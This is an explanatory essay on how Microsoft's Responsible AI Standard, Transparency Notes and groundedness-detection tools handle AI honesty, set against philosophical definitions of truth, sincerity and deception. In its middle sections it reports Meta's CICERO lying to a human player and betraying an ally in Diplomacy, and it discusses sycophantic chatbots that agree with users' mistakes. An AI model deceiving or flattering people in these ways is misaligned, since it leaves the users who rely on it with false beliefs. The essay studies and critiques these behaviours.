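# Groundedness and AI-disclosure requirements in Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

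## Microsoft's AI rules and the different meanings of honesty

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's set of internal requirements for staff who build and deploy AI systems. Microsoft also publishes documentation for customers who use those systems, and offers software that checks AI-written text against source documents. Together, these address honesty mainly through two duties, groundedness and AI disclosure. Groundedness means that the claims in an AI's answer should be supported by the source text the system received. AI disclosure means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something an AI made. An answer can satisfy both and still leave its reader with a false belief, so whether it counts as honest depends on how honesty is defined.

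### From principles to software

According to Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI*, the company drew up its first AI principles in 2016 and by 2018 had expanded them into the six published in *The Future Computed*: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and policy experts that Microsoft launched in 2017, helped write the six principles. Honesty is not one of them. Transparency comes closest, but its wording in Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, "AI systems should be understandable", concerns the system rather than the sentences it produces. Someone can understand what a chatbot is and what it can do, and still get a false answer from it.

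These principles are too loose for engineers to build to, so Microsoft turned them into tasks in the Standard. The company began using the first version internally in the fall of 2019. *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* (Microsoft, 2022) announced the second, which researchers, engineers and policy experts had spent about a year developing. This version breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements, the steps that product teams must take. Microsoft (2022) released the full text in June 2022 as *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which includes a goal on disclosing AI interactions.

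Microsoft was already worried at that point about people using AI to deceive others. The 2022 announcement discusses Custom Neural Voice, a product that makes a synthetic voice nearly identical to a real person's. Microsoft saw that people could use it to impersonate speakers and deceive listeners, so it restricted access and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. Chatbots that compose their own answers can also give users false beliefs when no person is deceiving them.

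Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) covers the years since. In 2023 the company wrote formal requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. In 2024 and 2025 it added guidance on newer capabilities such as persistent memory and autonomous agents. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then took part in rebuilding the Standard. The 2025–26 version has a Developer Chapter for the AI that Microsoft makes and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it deploys. Core requirements apply at every layer, from models through platform services to finished applications. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as emotionally sensitive conversations, for which Microsoft wrote a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. A draft Code of Conduct for the models that Microsoft trains itself followed in September 2026.

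Microsoft's AI rules bind different groups of people, and the Standard binds the company's own staff. Under the 2022 text, a team must complete an Impact Assessment, a written analysis of what the system could do to people and society, and get reviewers' approval before development starts. The company's Office of Responsible AI reviews the riskier cases, called Sensitive Uses, more closely. From July 2025 through June 2026, Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures don't show how often a reviewer stopped or changed something.

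Microsoft mostly gives customers information. Transparency Notes describe what a platform service can do, its limits and its intended uses. Since January 2026 Microsoft has also published 20 application cards and platform cards, a newer format for the same purpose. Customers also have duties under what Microsoft calls shared responsibility. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* divides responsibility according to the product. Microsoft runs all of a finished assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, while customers who build their own applications on its Azure cloud are responsible for much of the design. In both cases, the customer must train its users and make sure someone reviews the output.

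Finally, Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes software that customers can choose to use in the applications they build. Developers can send an AI's answer and its source document to a service called Azure AI Content Safety, which marks the parts of the answer that the document does not support. A further option, called correction, rewrites those parts to agree with the document.

### True answers and supported answers

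Ordinary talk of honesty covers at least five properties: truth, groundedness, sincerity, non-deception and disclosure. They come apart more often than one might expect.

Truth is the simplest of these meanings. "The Battle of Hastings took place in 1066" is true because of what happened in 1066, whatever anyone has written or believes. Groundedness is a relation between a statement and a text. In one of Microsoft's examples, the source gives a patient's name as Jane and the AI summary gives it as Kevin, so the software marks "Kevin" as ungrounded. The software can check the summary only against the record, so if a clerk typed the wrong name, "Jane" will still pass.

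In another of Microsoft's examples, the source document gives 2.2 as the latest version of a product called SuperWidget. Changing the facts of the example produces all four combinations. Microsoft's own case is at the bottom right.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | The document lists 2.2, the latest version is 2.2, and the AI answers 2.2. | The company has shipped 2.3, nobody has updated the document, and the AI answers 2.2. |
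| **Ungrounded** | The company has shipped 2.3, the document still lists 2.2, and the AI answers 2.3. | The document lists 2.2, the latest version is 2.2, and the AI answers 2.1. |

Microsoft recognizes that an answer can be true but ungrounded, or grounded but false. An older documentation page, *Evaluation and monitoring metrics for generative AI*, states that a factually correct answer counts as ungrounded if the sources cannot verify it. The page includes the instructions for the language model that does the scoring. An answer that follows from the source gets a 5, and one that the source either contradicts or leaves open gets a 1, so a correct statement that the source does not address scores the same as a contradiction. For grounded but false answers, Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date, which is sensible but makes the problem the customer's responsibility.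 The Decoder reported that when Microsoft launched its correction tool, it cautioned that the tool improves agreement with the source material but does not guarantee accuracy.

Its current definition is looser than that caution. It describes ungrounded output as "non-factual or inaccurate from what was present in the source materials", which conflates being false with being unsupported by the source. The two are easy to confuse because they coincide when the source is correct and complete, as it is in most of the documentation's examples.

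### Sincerity and disclosure

A sincere speaker says what they believe. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call this honesty, and keep the word truthfulness for a match between statements and the world. They define three properties of a system, each of which holds for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
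- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. Sincerity alone does not guarantee that a statement is true, and an insincere statement can be true by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre. To mislead his interrogators, a prisoner tells them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade has in fact gone to the cemetery.

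Groundedness has the same logical form as sincerity. If the system states S, then the document supports S. To conclude that S is true, one must also assume that the document supports only true statements. The document plays the role that beliefs play for a sincere speaker, so a grounded system with a bad source resembles a sincere person with mistaken beliefs.

In practice, anyone can open the document, but it is unclear what beliefs, if any, one can ascribe to a language model. That uncertainty is one reason Evans and colleagues would rather set standards for truthfulness than for honesty. Another is that if trainers reward a system for both honesty and some convenient falsehood, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. Microsoft's check avoids the question of belief because it compares one text with another.

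Disclosure concerns who or what is speaking. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts an incident with CICERO, a system Meta built to play the alliance-making board game *Diplomacy* with people. After its servers went down for ten minutes, a human player asked where it had been, and CICERO replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A visible "AI player" label would have shown the player that this was false, but it would not have revealed CICERO's deception in a game where it played France and promised to defend England after arranging with Germany to attack it.

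### Deception, with and without intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes deceives no one. A true statement can also deceive. For example, when John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, she truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, even though she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a reply a palter. People can also deceive by keeping quiet, and some philosophers extend the definition to keeping someone in a false belief they already hold, or to preventing them from learning something true, such as by hiding a page of the newspaper.

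Philosophers disagree about whether deception requires intent, even in humans. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers hold that she has deceived him inadvertently, while many others would call this misleading and reserve "deceive" for intentional acts. A second example is perhaps closer to a chatbot's situation. Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe, but he persuades Gertrude that it is, when it is actually dangerous. Because he did not disbelieve what he told her, the traditional definition does not count this as deception, though several philosophers think it should.

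Researchers who study AI have mostly chosen definitions of deception that leave out intent. Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The word "systematically" excludes accidents. They think there are good arguments that some current systems have beliefs and goals, on the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, but their definition does not depend on those arguments. Researchers can check whether a model that only plays roles falls into deceptive ones, and whether the words of a model that only predicts the next word lead people to true or false beliefs.

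Evans and colleagues similarly define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. To make this more precise, they suggest considering similar situations in which the facts differ or the speaker has different information. If the statement keeps following what benefits the speaker and hardly responds to the facts, it is a lie. A later survey with the same main title as Park's paper, *AI Deception* (2025), also ties deception to outcomes that benefit the system. That fits a game-playing program better than a chatbot whose flattery mainly benefits the company behind it.

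Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A sycophantic system agrees with a user who thinks a contract clause is harmless, and also with a user who thinks the same clause is a trap. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the agreement is a regular pattern and follows the user's view instead of the facts. They treat ordinary confabulations, the invented details that most people call hallucinations, as a separate problem. This is uncomfortable for a company that relies on groundedness, because this definition of deception includes sycophancy but mostly excludes the error the company's software looks for.

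The border is not very firm, though. Park and colleagues also count it as deception when a model repeats popular misconceptions, because its training rewarded imitating human text. The same training plausibly produces invented citations, so whether those count as deception seems to depend on how one describes the training's purpose.

Misleading framing gives a false impression through selection, emphasis or omission, without stating anything false. Mary's reply did this, and a summary or search answer can do the same. Evans and colleagues count avoiding it as part of what they call broad truthfulness, but they base their proposed standard on the narrower aim of not stating falsehoods because they think the broad notion is too vague to enforce fairly. Microsoft draws a related distinction in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, its guide to testing systems that fetch documents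 and write answers from them. In the guide, groundedness means that a response contains nothing from outside the source, while a separate score, response completeness, covers whether it leaves out critical information. A team that runs only the groundedness test won't detect the omission when a summary reports a drug's benefits but not its side effects.

### Whose beliefs, which error, whose duty

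Because "honesty" can refer to so many properties, it is more useful to ask whose beliefs a particular rule, tool or incident affects than to ask whether Microsoft's AI is honest. The obvious answer is the person typing a question, but a Transparency Note mainly protects a business that is deciding whether to build on a service from being misled, and a label on a synthetic video protects people who never used the tool that made it.

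Checking an answer against its sources guards against unsupported claims, and labelling an AI system guards against people mistaking it for a person. Evans and colleagues propose a different target, the "negligent falsehood", a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. An answer copied faithfully from an obviously outdated page could be a negligent falsehood even though its source supports it.

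The duty could fall on Microsoft, its customer or the model. Nobody can discipline a model as an employer disciplines an employee, so Evans and colleagues look to the people who build AI systems and those who instruct them. They also describe a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but the company arguably has. A similar problem arises when a customer's chatbot answers from a document the customer knows is out of date. The answer matches its source, and Microsoft has advised the customer to keep that source current, but the person who asked the question still gets a wrong answer.

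## What the Responsible AI Standard requires

The 2022 version of the Standard appears to be the latest that Microsoft has released in full. It has 17 goals, each with a note on when it applies. Microsoft dated the text June 2022, but AGORA, an online collection of AI governance documents, wrongly dates its unofficial copy 1 June 2024. The error matters because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Microsoft wrote this version before the public used chatbots every day.

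The Standard does not contain the words "grounded", "honest", "deceive", "sycophancy" or "hallucination". "False" appears only in "false positive" and "false negative", and "falsely" only in the goal on disclosure, which covers images, audio and video that could "falsely appear to be authentic". Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples before releasing the document, so its staff may have had unpublished guidance on these matters.

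More than 30 people wrote this version, including research scientists, lawyers and designers, according to a reference guide that Microsoft published later. They followed the European Union's proposed AI Act as they worked. Much of the detail suits systems that classify, predict or rank, such as a tool that sorts loan applications. Any requirements about honesty therefore have to come from broader goals: fitness for purpose (A3), intelligibility (T1), documentation (T2), disclosure (T3), and reliability and safety (RS1 to RS3).

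### Fitness for purpose, intelligibility and documentation

Goal A3 requires a system to provide a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. The team writes down how the system will solve that problem and how well each model's output represents the concept it is supposed to represent. For example, if software that reads emotions from faces outputs the label "angry", the team has to ask how well a facial expression represents anger.

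Microsoft did withdraw that capability when it released the 2022 text. IAPP's *Microsoft unveils framework for responsible AI* (2022) reported that the Standard ended the use of automated tools for inferring emotional state, gender and age from faces. *Ethical AI 2.0*, a news article on the same changes, added that existing customers could keep using them until June 2023. Neither account ties the decision to A3, but the withdrawal shows that complying with the Standard could require Microsoft to remove a product feature.

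A3 also requires the team to give customers evidence that the system is fit for each intended use. If that evidence is missing, or later evidence refutes the claim, the team has three options: stop advertising the use and alert current customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. It must then publish revised documentation. The wording doesn't make clear whether a team that closes the gap must also alert customers to the problem they had in the meantime.

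The last requirement, A3.8, is a single line requiring staff to "communicate with care about system benefits" and follow any applicable guidance from their attorney. This is the closest the text comes to a rule against Microsoft itself misleading people, but it applies to the company's marketing, not to what an AI writes. It has no metric or test. The mention of an attorney suggests that the drafters were at least as concerned with legal liability as with candour.

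Goal T1 applies to systems whose output is intended to inform decisions by or about people. The team must design the system so that the people who make the decisions and the people affected by them can understand its intended uses and interpret its behaviour. Both groups should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The team must document how its design discourages this bias.

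T1 then requires the team to test whether people can interpret the system's responses "reasonably well". Microsoft's reference guide credits this requirement to research by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues on data scientists and by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues on non-experts. Both studies persuaded the Standard's writers that their own intuitions about what people find intelligible could be wrong. Testing people's interpretations is arguably the most useful idea in the document for anyone concerned with deception, because deception depends on what people end up believing, which a check of the output alone can't measure. But T1 would not obviously apply to a chatbot that its makers intended only as entertainment, even if someone relied heavily on it.

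Goal T2 covers all AI systems. It requires Microsoft to publish a system's capabilities, intended uses, limitations and evidence of accuracy, including how far that evidence applies to uses outside the evaluation, for people who decide whether to employ the system or who build other systems on top of it. For platform services, this information goes into a Transparency Note, which the team must update every year and whenever functions, uses or known performance change. A tendency to invent facts would count as a limitation, so T2 would require Microsoft to disclose it but would not, by itself, require anyone to reduce it.

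### When people must learn that AI is involved

Goal T3, on disclosure, is the one that most readers would recognise as a rule about honesty. Either of two conditions triggers it:

- The system "impersonates interactions with humans", as a conversational chatbot does.
- The system generates or manipulates images, audio or video that could falsely appear authentic.

The disclosure requirement for conversational systems has an exception for cases where the circumstances or context make it obvious that an AI system is in use. A navigation app that reads out directions presumably needs no disclosure. The Standard does not specify to whom the use of AI must be obvious, and a chat window that looks automated to a software engineer might not to someone who has never used one. The exception does not cover synthetic media. The maker of a realistic video generator cannot skip disclosure by arguing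 that everyone knows what the tool does, since the video may reach people who have never heard of the tool.

Once T3 applies, the team must identify everyone who will use the system or be exposed to it, and design it so that these people learn what type of AI system they are dealing with. The team must also label any image, audio or video output meant for use outside the system. T3 doesn't require labels on text, so if a user asks an assistant for a realistic portrait and a letter of recommendation, only the portrait needs one.

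The more natural reading is that the duty to inform does not cover the letter's recipient, because the Standard names three media for labelling and omits text. The recipient could also be read as someone "exposed to" the system, which would extend the duty to them. A writing tool that does not imitate a conversation would probably fall outside T3 altogether. Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report gives a practical reason for treating text differently, which is that people easily edit text and move it between file formats, and this interferes with attaching provenance metadata. A tamper-evident record is therefore hard to attach. A visible line at the foot of a letter would be much easier to add, though the recipient would see it only if the sender left it in.

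T3 also requires the team to test whether the people it identified are actually informed, so a notice that nobody reads should fail. The test covers only whether people are informed about the type of system, not whether the system's answers are true.

### How a goal becomes a release criterion

Most of these goals require Responsible Release Criteria, the results that a team wants to see before it releases a system. Suppose a team is building an assistant that uses the company handbook to answer employees' questions about their benefits. Under Goal A3, the team defines the problem, chooses performance metrics and types of error, and sets a criterion for each. It might decide that the handbook must support 95% of the answers, and that no more than one answer in a thousand may misstate a payment. It then writes an evaluation plan, runs the tests, records the results and decides how often to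 repeat the tests.

The figures in this example are invented, because the Standard contains none. The team decides what to measure and where to set the pass mark. Reviewers must approve the Impact Assessment, but nothing in the 2022 text requires them to approve the pass mark. This flexibility is justified because a spelling checker and a medical tool should not have the same acceptable error rate, but it also allows a team to meet its criteria by choosing easy ones.

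Under RS1, the first of the reliability and safety goals, the team sets acceptable error rates and the operating conditions in which they hold, such as input quality. For the benefits assistant, a current handbook would be one of those conditions. RS2 requires the team to list predictable failures and their effects on people. If a failure is likely to harm someone, the team should prevent it by design or, if it can't, build a fallback, such as having the assistant refer the employee to a human adviser. The team must also plan for failures it did not foresee, including how long it would take to switch off a feature or roll back the whole system. RS3 covers monitoring after release, with channels for complaints from customers and the public.

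What follows a missed criterion depends on the goal:

| Goal | What the team tests | What it must do if the result falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A3, fitness for purpose | Performance and types of error | If evidence does not support a use: withdraw the use and alert customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system |
| T1, intelligibility | Whether people can interpret the output | Consult reviewers and plan how to manage the gap until the team can close it |
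| T3, disclosure | Whether people know what type of AI system they face | No clause of its own |
| RS1, reliability and safety | Error rates under stated conditions | Work on the failures; if the criteria remain out of reach, reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |
| RS3, monitoring | Repeated tests after release | Consult reviewers, then develop and carry out a plan to close the gap |

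None of these clauses automatically bars release when a system misses a criterion. The plan under T1 is for managing a gap that still exists, which seems to allow a team to release the system with that gap. If a Sensitive Use needs stricter criteria that the system can't meet, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed.

T3 has no clause for missed criteria, which may be an oversight, since both T1 and the goal on human oversight have one. RS3 partly fills the gap because teams must repeat the disclosure tests after release. But RS3 concerns targets that a system "no longer" satisfies, which fits a chatbot that used to pass better than one that never did. Otherwise, teams have only a general duty to escalate unresolved issues to the Office of Responsible AI.

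### How ungrounded content entered the rules

Under the 2022 text, an invented answer would have counted as one error type among many, and only if a team thought to list it. The requirements that Microsoft added for generative AI in 2023 do not appear to be public either, but its transparency reports describe them. They follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. Teams map an application's risks, measure how often they occur, and manage them, while governance sets policies and responsibilities.

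Microsoft's 2024 account mentions groundedness in all three practical steps, which are mapping, measuring and managing risks. In mapping, the team behind Copilot Studio, a tool that lets people who can't program build chatbots, listed ungrounded responses as a key risk. In measuring, the company names groundedness as its first metric, before relevance and rates of violent or hateful content. In managing, teams supply a model with source material and write a system message, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. Teams that have to evaluate the potential for ungrounded content get central tools for measuring it, and senior experts review the results before launch and can add requirements. This is firmer than the 2022 text, which leaves the choice of metric to the team.

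Under the requirements as described, interfaces should also encourage users to edit and verify what the AI writes, and a notice should warn them that it may contain inaccuracies. Applications should disclose the role of generative AI in interactions and label AI-generated visual content, but the labelling requirement again does not cover text.

Copilot Studio is the best-documented case. The team raised the pass rate for questions on appropriate topics from 88.6% to 95.7% by adjusting the system message. Within a week of the change, the share of questions that chatbots answered also rose by 6%. This is encouraging because the easy way to avoid unsupported answers is to decline more questions. The team also added citations and improved their accuracy from 85% to 90%, which still leaves one in ten wrong. These numbers are hard to interpret as evidence about the rules, because Microsoft does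 not explain what counted as a pass or what figure the team needed for launch.

Reviewers of Sensitive Uses also found a groundedness problem in chatbots, which could give realistic but incorrect answers about people when a question fell outside the source material. Microsoft's example is a workplace benefits chatbot that someone asks about an employee's performance. Its source contains nothing on the subject, so any answer is made up and can damage the reputation of someone who never used the chatbot. The remedies were instructions on which questions to answer, better source material, and keeping private data separate.

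Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes more administrative changes than substantive ones on this point. The company updated its generative AI requirements in 2024 and added policies for developing models. It built an internal tool that gathers the Standard's requirements into one workflow, with a dashboard showing which teams have completed them. Experts advised on more than 1,300 generative AI cases that year. Microsoft also included groundedness when it tested Phi-3, a family of small language models, with simulated hostile conversations. Over several rounds of testing and retraining, harmful content fell by 75% on average, but the report gives no separate figure for groundedness.

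According to the same report, every "incident-level" event in 2024 involved someone acting maliciously, and none came from an AI malfunction or from benign use. Copilot must have given ordinary users some unsupported answers that year, so these evidently fell below the threshold for an incident. The company's most serious response process seems to have dealt with attacks on its systems, while a user whom Copilot misinformed would have had to use a feedback button, a slower way to reach a product team.

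### The Standard since 2025–26

In the re-engineered Standard, the Developer Chapter includes systems that Microsoft builds for particular customers. It divides the company's AI into three categories: models, such as MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft trained itself; platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, on which customers build their own agents; and finished applications, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. An application may contain another company's model and still count as Microsoft's own, so Copilot stays under the Developer Chapter even though it uses an OpenAI model.

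In each category, the core requirements begin with a duty to "know" the technology, which Microsoft describes as identifying the capabilities or uses that need further assessment. Those findings trigger scenario requirements, such as those for agents that act on a user's behalf or for the most capable models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) presents this structure as a way to keep up with technical change, since the company can revise the rules for one scenario without rewriting the rest. Microsoft's summary page notes that the new version also absorbs some policies that used to be separate.

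The Standard's first Deployer Chapter covers third-party applications that Microsoft offers to the public or gives its own employees. Staff first assess an application from its developer's documentation, including how it marks AI-generated content. They then evaluate the risks of the planned use, including insufficient accuracy, and record any remaining risks and their reasons for going ahead. After launch, they monitor the application and respond to problems. They must also inform users of its intended uses and limitations. Much of this resembles T1 and T2. Users should be able to interpret outputs correctly, and the design should discourage inappropriate reliance.

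Microsoft's 2026 case studies suggest that groundedness is now a routine part of review. The team behind Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, tested whether it stayed grounded in relevant content, but the report gives no scores. Cowork's outputs also carry a note telling recipients that AI helped produce them. Many of those outputs are emails, so this goes beyond what T3 required for text in 2022. For an assistant on Microsoft's own website, teams run automated groundedness tests and halt deployment if the results miss a quality threshold. This is stricter than the plan T1 called for, though Microsoft does not disclose the threshold.

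The team behind Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, went beyond checking answers against available sources and also treated reliance on poor sources as a risk. It used a framework from the US National Academy of Medicine to favour credible sources, and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. The team also worried about answers that are correct but incomplete. A user who mentions calf pain may leave out a recent long-haul flight, for example, so the assistant asks follow-up questions with the user's consent. Both measures address weaknesses in the ordinary groundedness check, but it is not clear from Microsoft's account whether the Standard required them or the team chose them because the product is medical.

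The full text of the new version does not seem to be public. Microsoft has described it in the 2026 report, a blog post and a summary page. *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered the changes on 2 September, drawing on the report. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether groundedness is a core requirement or applies only in certain scenarios, whether there is a minimum score, or what happens when a team misses one. They also cannot tell whether T3's exception for obvious cases survives, whether text now needs a label, or whether the Standard now includes the words "deceive" or "sycophancy". In 2022 outsiders could compare a Microsoft product with the wording of the rule, but now they depend more on the Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, that office wrote the Standard and also makes sure that internal projects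 align with it.

### Duties for teams or rules for models?

Every requirement in the 2022 text is an instruction to staff, who must define, document, design, evaluate and publish. No requirement has the form "do not claim to be human" or "do not assert what the source does not support". The Standard can therefore be read as a set of duties on design teams that leaves open what a model may say. On that reading, a team could complete every step and its chatbot could still tell someone a falsehood without anybody having broken a rule.

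A company can govern what a model says only through the people who build it. A chatbot that persuaded users it was human would fail T3, which requires that users be informed they are interacting with AI, so the team's duty in effect bars the chatbot from claiming to be human. A groundedness criterion similarly limits how often a model may go beyond its source. Teams also write direct rules for models to meet the Standard. Microsoft gives the example of a system message that guided Copilot in Bing to cite its sources.

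Microsoft's handling of the 2024 elections is an even better example. It set rules for how its generative AI tools should answer questions about where and when to vote and who was running. The tools had to give a demonstrably reliable answer that directed the user to an authoritative source, send the user to a search engine or similar tool, or refuse to answer. These rules limited what the models could say and were meant to make answers true as well as grounded.

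A defender of the Standard could add that its general clauses cover problems its drafters didn't have in mind. RS2 requires teams to list predictable failures. Flattery is by now a predictable failure of chatbots, so a conscientious team should list it, even though the Standard never uses the word "sycophancy".

The Standard does bear on what models say, but on most subjects the 2022 text leaves each team to decide which falsehoods matter. Elections are an exception, because Microsoft chose that subject centrally and gave every team the same guidance. If a team measures user satisfaction but never tests whether its chatbot agrees with users' mistakes, a flattering chatbot can meet every criterion the team has set.

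Release criteria also set acceptable error rates. A 95% criterion allows five unsupported answers in a hundred, and unless the team has defined separate error types, a wrong office address counts the same as an invented accusation against a colleague. Evans and colleagues apply the term "negligent falsehood" to individual statements, so under their proposal someone who received one of the five bad answers could complain that it was negligent. Under the 2022 Standard, that person could show only that the answer was wrong, and the team could reply that it had expected about that many errors.

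## What Microsoft tells customers: Transparency Notes and application cards

The Transparency Notes that goal T2 requires are long public web pages that customers can read before they build on a service. Microsoft listed one for Azure OpenAI among the resources it had published for customers in 2023. Other companies use Azure OpenAI to build applications on OpenAI's models, so this note covers many chatbots that do not carry Microsoft's name.

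### From notes to cards

In 2026 Microsoft began using updated templates for model documentation and new ones for platform cards, which cover platform services, and application cards, which cover finished products. It attributes the format of its 20 new cards to changing regulation, research by its partners, and customers who wanted concrete guidance on responsible use. Its index for security products lists eight application cards, including one for an assistant that summarises security incidents for analysts.

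Microsoft seems to be replacing the older notes with application cards product by product. It retired the note for Microsoft 365 Copilot on 17 February 2026 and moved its contents into an application card. The Azure OpenAI note was still in use in April, with entries for models as recent as GPT-5.4. The consumer version of Copilot, used with a personal account, also still has a note, which Microsoft (2026) dated 10 November, while organisations get an application card.

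For now, a careful buyer has to read several documents. The Microsoft 365 Copilot card refers readers to the Azure OpenAI note for the limits of the OpenAI models that Copilot uses. That note refers them to OpenAI's system cards, which are the developer's own accounts of its models' risks. Copilot also uses models from Anthropic, which has its own system cards.

Unlike the Azure OpenAI note, the application cards for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Copilot Cowork, its task-performing agent, describe how Microsoft tested the product and separate advice for the organisation that deploys it from advice for the employee who uses it.

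### What Microsoft admits about ungrounded content

Microsoft warns in the Azure OpenAI note that the models can fabricate content that sounds reasonable and can misrepresent a trusted source even when they draw on it. The service does not fact-check customer or user input. Giving a model trusted documents makes inaccurate answers less likely but does not eliminate them. Customers can also adjust settings, such as how many documents the system retrieves and whether it must limit its answers to them.

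The note's list of intended uses is hard to reconcile with this. For one use, answering questions from trusted documents, Microsoft writes that "the application doesn't generate answers ungrounded in trusted source documentation." Nobody can promise that of a model that sometimes misrepresents its sources. Microsoft may mean the sentence as a requirement that customers design their applications to decline when the documents contain no answer. But a buyer who skims the list could easily read it as a description of what the product does.

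Microsoft recommends fine-tuning (training a model further on a customer's own examples) as a way to make responses stick to the information in a prompt, but not as the only measure where grounding is important.

The Microsoft 365 Copilot card defines ungrounded content as content that "appears correct but isn't present in source materials". This is better than the definition in the Azure OpenAI note, which confuses false content with unsupported content. According to the card, Copilot adds text from files and messages the user already has permission to see to the user's request, and sends everything to a language model. It then checks the response, partly by searching the organisation's data again. Microsoft acknowledges that a summary may still contain information that was not in the sources. Where possible, Copilot links to the documents it used so that the reader can check.

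Copilot can also answer using only what the model learned in training. Such an answer has no grounding source to compare it with and no link for the reader to follow.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Copilot Cowork warns that Cowork may produce inaccurate information when an organisation's own data is incomplete or outdated, a risk the other two documents mostly leave implicit. An email that accurately quotes a two-year-old price list can therefore be grounded but false.

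### Unsuitable uses and overreliance

Microsoft tells Azure OpenAI customers that the models are not suitable for open-ended content generation, because people who can ask for anything are more likely to get offensive or harmful text. It says the models are also unsuitable where up-to-date, accurate information is crucial, unless the customer has human reviewers or is searching its own documents and has verified that the system works for that purpose. It also tells customers to avoid uses that could seriously injure someone, such as diagnosing patients, or that could affect someone's access to credit, work or housing.

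The cards repeat much of this. For Cowork, Microsoft also rules out work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings and medical decisions. Microsoft softens many of these warnings by adding that human review can reduce the risk, so in practice they often call for a human check rather than forbid the use.

Microsoft does not follow the first piece of advice itself. Its consumer Copilot runs partly on OpenAI models, and Microsoft invites people to use it for conversation on many topics and for poems, jokes and stories. This may be justified, because Microsoft adds filters and web search that another company would have to set up for itself. Still, a developer who compares the two documents could reasonably conclude that Microsoft doesn't mean the warning literally.

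Both application cards have an entry on overreliance, which Microsoft defines as accepting incorrect or incomplete outputs, mainly because the mistakes are hard to detect. Microsoft lists consequences from lost productivity to physical harm. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it addresses overreliance by adding disclaimers and asking users to check the answers. The Azure OpenAI note has no separate entry on overreliance, but Microsoft does suggest that developers remind users to review outputs before sharing them.

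Relying on users to catch errors is a weak remedy when the errors are hard to detect. There is also reason to doubt that users will check carefully. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, its researchers found that people tended to report less critical thinking when they used AI for a task. This is an association based on people's own impressions, so it does not prove that AI made anyone careless.

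Cowork has a stronger safeguard. Before it sends an email or posts a message, it shows the user a preview to approve. But users can turn off these prompts for one type of action for the rest of a conversation, and a preview helps only someone who knows enough to spot the mistake. A user who asked Cowork to look up a price because they didn't know it may not notice that the price in the email is outdated.

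### Tests without results

None of the three documents gives an error rate. Microsoft tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on factual questions, summaries and tasks that required understanding several documents, and used language models to judge the answers. Poor results included unsupported claims and missing or irrelevant citations. Microsoft also tested Cowork for groundedness and checked whether it completed tasks and wrote to the right recipients.

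A Microsoft research group has found serious problems with using one AI system to judge another's output. Microsoft reports that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about a system's safety. In the cards, Microsoft describes using AI judges but doesn't mention this finding, although it says in the Cowork card that it refined its tests against human judgement.

In these documents, Microsoft broadly takes good performance to mean that the application does what its users expect. It doesn't use simple accuracy because two users can disagree about how useful the same output is. This definition works much better for a birthday poem than for groundedness, since whether a document contains a particular sales figure does not depend on anyone's expectations.

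Defining performance by expectations also creates a problem for honesty, because an assistant that agrees with a user's mistake does what the user expects and so counts as performing well. In the consumer note, Microsoft describes Copilot as an assistant that "reflects the user's preferences", which is fine for tone and format but a poor standard for facts.

A better argument for leaving out error rates is that they depend on the model, the documents and the questions, and Microsoft changes its models often. A single figure could mislead a customer whose files are messier than the test files. But Microsoft could publish a figure with the test conditions and the date. It has released pass rates before, for Copilot Studio.

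The error rate affects what a customer should do. An office that receives 1,000 answers a week would get 50 wrong answers at an error rate of 5% and two at 0.2%. At the higher rate it would probably need someone to check every answer, while at the lower rate it might manage with spot checks. A warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't help the office decide, because it is true at both rates. The 2022 text of T2 calls for evidence of accuracy, and a description of test methods provides little of it.

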